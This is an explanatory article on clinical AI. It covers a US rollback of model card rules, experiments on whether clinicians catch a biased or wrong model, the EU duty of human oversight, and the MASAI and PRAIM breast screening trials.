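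The department's health technology office, ONC, has now withdrawn it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and abolished only 14, but did remove every model card requirement for predictive tools, along with the duty to manage their risks. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what providers need and will increase competition. The department estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

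A model card would not have replaced the Michigan study. Epic's information sheet already gave a performance figure, and the model scored below it in that study. A model card's list of inputs and definition of sepsis would have been more useful. A hospital that saw that the inputs included medication orders, and that the labels were based on billing codes, would have had reason to test the model before relying on it.

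National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that developers still have obligations under their customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules. But from 28 December, a hospital may have to negotiate with the developer to learn what goes into a sepsis score, and it has little leverage if it depends on that developer for its entire record system.

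## Whether doctors can catch a faulty model, with or without explanations

Hospitals that use models like these usually leave the final decision to a doctor or nurse, who can ignore the model's answer. Regulators rely on this safeguard too. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But reviewers improve on the model only if they are more likely to reject its wrong answers than its right ones. Researchers can test this by deliberately showing clinicians wrong answers.

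### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a large test of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

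The clinicians judged two patients without help and six with a model's ratings. Three of those ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to receive heatmaps as well, while the other 231 received only the ratings. Each accuracy in the table is the starting figure of 73.0% plus the reported change.

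| What the clinicians had | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Accurate model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did not offset the harm from the biased model. Clinicians who used that model with heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who used it without them, but the true effect could be anything from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss the model caused.

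Without heatmaps, the biased model did about four times as much harm as the accurate one did good. On these figures, clinicians who got more than about a fifth of their ratings from the biased model would do better with no model. With heatmaps, the break-even point is about a third.

A clinician who knew how to read the maps could see the fault. For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, realise that the model was therefore not detecting pneumonia, and disregard its rating. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. The participants were general hospital clinicians filling in a survey, and radiologists might have found the maps more useful.

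### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have been right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The next 40 included 12 that were wrong.

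| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the middle column includes whatever the radiologists gained from correct ones, and nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

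*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, found a sharper difference by experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Each group had only three readers, so one who trusted the AI unusually much or little could shift the result considerably.

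A real product can also mislead experienced readers, especially when it fails to flag a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. The system had missed 14 cancers in the set, and the readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

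The set also included 14 women without cancer whom the system had wrongly flagged. The readers recalled fewer of these women for further tests with the flags than without them, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Following the flags would have meant recalling more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they worked unaided. After the system marked three areas on her images, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two still wanted to recall her. Low scores may have reassured the readers.

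So the readers recalled fewer women in both groups, but this could also be because they were more relaxed the second time. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot separate that effect from the AI's. The system was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening. The researchers still advise vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss a false alarm, AuntMinnie reports. But they warn against adding more flags, which take time to check. The median reading time was 25 seconds with no flags and 34 seconds with four or more. In a separate study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.

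Clinicians can make the opposite mistake and ignore a model that is better than they are. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural network that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Nobody has studied the reasons. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation could have made the dispatchers hesitate, but also mentions the network's many false alerts, which could have had the same effect as the sepsis alarms.

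*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, says that recent studies call into question the common assumption that a human and a machine will catch each other's errors. The mammogram readers followed the machine too often and the dispatchers followed it too seldom. Neither group had a good way to tell which of the machine's answers were wrong, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

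### How to compute a heatmap

The simplest heatmaps are made with the same kind of slope calculation as training, but without changing the weights. For each pixel, a program calculates how steeply the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the steepest slopes.

A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on one of the network's last layers. By then the network has typically reduced the picture to a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 cells, with a few hundred numbers for each cell. Each number measures how strongly a certain learned pattern is present there. The program first gives each pattern k a weight αₖ, the average slope of the score with respect to that pattern's numbers across the grid. Then it calculates the heat of each cell:

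heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + α₃A₃ + ...)

Aₖ is the strength of pattern k in that cell. Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 2 and −1. In one cell their strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, so the heat is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the cell is bright. In another their strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, so the sum is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The formula replaces this with zero, so the cell stays dark and looks the same as a cell that made no difference, although it contained evidence against the disease.

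Finally, the program stretches the grid of only 49 numbers over the original picture and smooths it to make the coloured overlay on the X-ray. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

Even a correct heatmap shows which pixels influenced the network's output but not what it detected in them. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the network detected the haze of pneumonia, a chest drain or the noise of a particular scanner. The patch is in a medically plausible place in all three cases, and a doctor who sees haze there will probably assume that the network detected it too.

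Slopes can also miss a decisive cue. Suppose a network gives its highest score if it detects either of two signs, and a patient has both. Making either sign slightly fainter doesn't change the score, because the other is enough. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the map leaves out both signs even though they alone determined the score.

Other methods explain a model's output without looking inside the model. One called LIME hides different parts of the picture many times, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Hildt describes a study that applied LIME to three networks for grading Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were right more than 82% of the time, but LIME marked partly different brain areas for each. The networks may depend on different areas, or LIME may have approximated some of the networks badly, and a doctor who has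 only one network and its LIME map cannot tell which.

### Testing the heatmaps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test of whether a heatmap depends on what a network has learned. If it does, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

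Plain slope maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced much the same crisp pictures even when the network's higher layers were random. These pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. They look convincing because people expect the evidence to lie along an object's outline.

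A map can pass this test and still mislead, since the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Adriel Saporta and colleagues used a stricter test in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They compared seven heatmap methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM came closest to the outlines, but all the methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists, especially on small findings and those with complicated shapes. The comparison alone cannot show whether the maps were inaccurate or the networks relied on something outside the outlines.

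Doctors would most need heatmaps to reveal spurious correlations they do not already suspect. In a 2022 paper cited by Hatherley and colleagues, Adebayo's team found that post hoc explanations may fail to do this. Researchers have still got good leads from heatmaps, as in the COVID-19 and retina studies, but they then had to test those leads with follow-up experiments, which a doctor with one map and a patient waiting has no time to run.

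### The dispute over explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam concluded in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that doctors should not rely on such explanations for decisions about individual patients. A doctor looking at a heatmap has to guess what in the bright area mattered, and people tend to guess whatever makes the model's answer seem sensible. The three authors accept that developers can use explanations to look for faults in a model as a whole. They recommend thorough internal and external validation to check that a model is safe and effective.

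Some experiments support their pessimism. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, acknowledge that in one experiment, explanations with no real content raised people's trust about as much as genuine ones did. In another they cite, explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

Defenders of explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heatmaps along with the model's answers were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the answers. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which the clinicians in Jabbour's study could not do reliably. In other work, explanations helped people predict how a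 model's answer would change if its input changed.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that human experts' explanations can be biased and can make people overconfident, so it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. This argument is less persuasive, because a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question or ask them to look at the X-ray again, but can't do either with a heatmap. The faults in human explanations are also not evidence that a heatmap helps.

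The two X-ray experiments are compatible. A lung lesion is in a particular place, so a map of where the model found it gives radiologists most of what they need to check the answer. If the bright spot on the map covers two crossing ribs, the radiologist can dismiss it. The cause of respiratory failure is harder to check this way, because signs of all three diseases can appear in the same parts of the lungs.

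### Explanations in words

A language model's written explanation can at least describe what the model supposedly found in the bright area. The explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's scan.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received answers from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats.

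| Format of the answer | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, likeliest first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, which may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped thinking of other possibilities. But radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, so that comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

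The 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere. GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases when it produced its reasoning first. Radiologists followed right answers about nine times in ten, so that case could account for up to 4.5 points. They were also more willing to follow some of the right answers when they saw the reasoning. On the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the single diagnosis and 96% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and another analysis that allowed for the model's errors still favoured the reasoning. Although the experiment is good evidence that the format helped, it is only weak evidence that radiologists caught more mistakes because of it.

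Citations are another kind of explanation in words, and in principle a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the guideline and textbook passages it based each answer on. The study gave 46 physicians 16 questions each. For each question, they answered alone, read CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

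The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

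Three physicians rated the passages for 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority view. The published percentages imply that CORA was right on about 143 of the 154 questions where a passage seemed to support its answer, and on 25 of the other 38. Apparent support was therefore a useful sign of a correct answer on average. But 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers also seemed to be supported, and a physician who relied on apparent support would have accepted all 11.

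The figure of 8 out of 23 is imprecise, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who was already half persuaded may have judged a passage more favorably. No group received CORA's answers without citations, so some of the improvement could have come from having a chance to reconsider.

Hatherley and colleagues recommend making doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. All 46 physicians in the study had done so, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of those 23 cases. Committing first may help, but it didn't prevent these errors.

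An explanation helps a doctor catch errors only if it looks worse to that doctor when the answer is wrong. On a heatmap, a misplaced bright spot looks worse to radiologists searching for a lesion, but bright bones look worse only to someone who knows what a heatmap means. A textbook passage about the right disease can look fine beside the wrong answer. Studies also differ in whether they measure doctors' accuracy or how often doctors catch the model's errors. If a doctor is right 75% of the time and a model 90%, a doctor who always follows the model improves by 15 percentage points but catches none of its errors. An explanation that merely persuades doctors to follow the model can therefore raise their average accuracy, as long as the model is usually right.

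### Detection after months of routine use

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using one.

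In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the rate among patients they examined without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it. The centres also became busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may find less. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, still below the earlier rate without it. The AI apparently made up for part of the drop, but if lost skill had been the only change, one would expect doctors using a useful detection system to do better than unaided doctors had before. The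 patients or the working conditions may therefore have changed as well.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built up over 2,000 procedures. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Taib and colleagues later found some evidence of reduced attention in the mammogram readers whose eyes they tracked. The readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second on cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. The change is small, and the researchers measured it while the AI was on, so it doesn't show that the habit persists once the AI is off.

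The difference matters because doctors might recover quickly from lapses of attention but would need practice to rebuild a lost skill. Trainees could be worse off than doctors with either problem if they never acquire the skill. They are also the most easily swayed by wrong suggestions. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Paola Clauser asks for particular care in preparing them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomise doctors to work with or without AI for much longer and then test them all without it.

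### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes this safeguard a legal duty. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

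These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including the classification of emergency calls, which would cover a system like the one in Copenhagen. The 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices.

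The experiments suggest that a hospital could meet the wording of the duty and still get little protection. Jabbour's clinicians were free to disregard the biased model, and half of them had a tool for interpreting it. Awareness may not be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions made doctors less accurate despite their training in AI. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch's other suggestions include showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability fits the Act's approach well. Showing a probability would help less with a biased model, because the bias affects the probability too.

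A provider could instead measure whether oversight works. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. A provider could mix cases the system is known to get wrong into a set of ordinary ones, give them all to the kind of clinicians who will use the product, and count how many wrong answers and how many right answers the clinicians reject. Such a test can include only errors someone has already found. If the developers of a pneumonia model do not know that it treats asthma as protective, they won't think to include asthma patients whom it would wrongly send home.

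## Breast screening with AI, tested in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can measure the harm from errors that nobody anticipated. If a model overlooks a kind of breast cancer that its developers never considered, the tumours will still grow, and doctors will diagnose them later. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested an opaque model in this way on more than 100,000 women, is probably the best case for judging such a system by its results alone.

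### One radiologist or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two breast radiologists normally read the images. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a shortage of these radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by the university's Kristina Lång randomly assigned 105,934 women to the standard reading or to a method that used AI.

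In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests.

Most of the saving comes from reading fewer mammograms a second time. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that about 10% of 117,709 Norwegian mammograms scored 10 with the version of the AI used in the trial. If only that 10% are read twice, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, compared with the 44% measured in the trial.

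Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports a rate of 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, a difference of 29%, with no significant rise in false positives.

### Why cancers between screenings are a better test

A higher detection rate is not necessarily good for patients, because some of the tumours that screening finds would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary operations and other treatment. A programme that found many harmless tumours and missed the dangerous ones could still have an excellent detection rate.

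Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists miss some of them on the mammogram, and others grow quickly afterwards. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so if AI helps radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

Interval cancers also provide a better reference standard, because they are found regardless of the model's score. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, point out that studies of old mammograms usually cannot establish whether a woman had cancer if only the model flagged her, because no doctor examined her further at the time.

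Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect. A model might detect signs that people can't, but many of these mammograms may have contained no signs to detect.

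### The final results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January. Lund University gives the total numbers of interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
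| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main aim was to show that the AI method was not much worse than standard reading, which makes this a non-inferiority trial. This design suits a method that saves nearly half the reading work, since a health service might want it even if it found cancers only as well as before. Researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, here 20% more interval cancers, and then calculate the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

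The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range is an 18% increase, just inside the 20% limit, so the AI method passed. Such an increase would mean about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Many reports of the trial emphasise a reduction in interval cancers. The headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, gives the reduction as 12%. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a rate 12% lower with AI. But the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI caused a reduction. A fair coin tossed 175 times will split at least as unevenly as 82 to 93 more than four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%, a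 trial would need more than a million women, about 11 times as many as this one had.

The percentage difference is larger for aggressive subtypes, with 27% fewer in the AI group (43 versus 59). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, and Gommers and her colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

### The extra cancers

The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it.

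Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest would mean that the control group has similar tumours nobody has found yet, or that the AI group includes more overdiagnosis. Sensitivity rises in both cases. Even if the 76 extra detections with AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen by 4.6 points to 78.4%, compared with the actual rise of 6.7 points.

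The type of tumour gives some indication. In-situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports nearly equal sensitivity for them, 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. But the same arithmetic as before gives about 68 in-situ cancers found at screening with AI and 45 without, or about 50% more with AI. So of the 76 extra cancers, about 23 were in situ and about 53 were invasive.

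The European panel thinks the many small invasive tumours suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a small invasive tumour might also never have harmed the woman. The next screening round will provide better evidence. If AI mostly found tumours early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round, especially advanced ones. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study this. The trial did not address whether fewer women die when AI is used.

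### The German study

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It tested a different product, Vara MG, which tags mammograms that it scores as clearly normal. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious mammograms normal, Vara MG then shows an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues, whose team included people from the manufacturer, say that showing the alert only after the radiologist's initial judgement limits automation bias.

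The reported detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same. However, the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together.

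The researchers learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely its radiologists were to use AI on an image with that tag. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. This made the two groups comparable in their radiologists and tags.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
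| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Adjusting for differences between the groups accounts for more than half of the reported gain in detection, and turns a higher recall rate with AI into a slightly lower one. The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers found almost no effect when they applied it to a sham intervention that should have had none. But the result depends on the researchers having identified the right differences, which they would not have needed to do in a randomised trial.

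The alerts provide evidence that depends less on the adjustment. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. But radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

PRAIM also gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis. About 60% of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers still need two to three years of follow-up to learn what happened to interval cancers.

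Neither study let a model read mammograms alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and 16.7% more cancers would still have been detected in the AI group than in the control group. They made this calculation without data on interval cancers. They also cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Jessie Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

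### The comparison with aspirin

Nobody can say in usable terms why Transpara gives a particular mammogram a score of 10. A common defence of opaque models is that this matters little, because doctors have long helped patients with drugs that they knew worked but couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

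A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials refuted that theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. If trials are better evidence than theories, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand how it works may lead to more deaths.

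This defence requires a lot of testing. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and the same principle would restrict a model to the decisions it has been tested on. That would have ruled out using the Pittsburgh pneumonia models to decide which patients could go home.

A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily benefit patients more, because a doctor has to interpret its answer. A less accurate model could lead to better treatment if doctors understood it better. This objection applies only partly to MASAI, because the trial measured the results of radiologists using the software.

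Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor does not have to follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

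- comparison with known solutions and with experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects the problem or is an artefact of the model
- a record of successes and failures in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that a program that explains an opaque model only moves the problem, because someone then has to justify trusting the explanation. This is a fair objection to heatmaps and other post hoc explanations, but has less force against a model that people can read directly, like Caruana's pneumonia curves. They don't dismiss transparency altogether. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that the earlier paper first says reliability doesn't require transparency and later says it does.

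Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis. To keep the baby safe, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another with the same aim might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, a reliable score in breast screening doesn't determine how many healthy women a programme should recall to find one more cancer.

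Their list tells doctors what kinds of evidence to look for, but not how much is enough or how long it stays valid.

### When the product changes

Véliz and colleagues think the comparison with aspirin is weakest on this last point. Aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change. Even an unchanged model can become wrong when the world changes. In their example, a model learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still rates doubtful cases from that area as serious. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm. This overtreatment is hard to identify in individual patients, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal it.

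MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out. The new version has a different network design and, according to the company, more training data from different scanners and breast centres. A hospital that installs the current version therefore does not get the model used in the trial, whereas an aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one from an old trial.

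Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the same Norwegian mammograms. The cancers in the table are those that doctors found at screening and those that appeared in the next two years.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Mammograms that scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers that scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
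| False alarms by radiologists that scored 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version looks better on average. Although the figure for interval cancers is nearly unchanged, 23 of the 200 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. Eleven of the 737 screen-detected cancers also fell below 10, including three that both radiologists had found suspicious. Under MASAI's rules, those eleven women would now have their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two, while 58 others with cancer would gain a second reader.

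Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the higher scores in the size, grade or appearance of the tumours. The new version may be better at recognising areas that differ between the two breasts. The researchers expect it might find even more cancers than the version in MASAI, but warn that the effect on recalls and false positives is unknown. The new version gives a score of 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, and its scores and marks could affect how radiologists read those images.

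Moving an unchanged model to a new hospital can also cause problems, as it did with chest X-ray models. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google model in the British health service. On 115,973 old mammograms, the model found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new data differed so much from the old that the researchers had to reset the model's threshold. In a system like MASAI's, a similar shift could send too many or too few mammograms to two radiologists.

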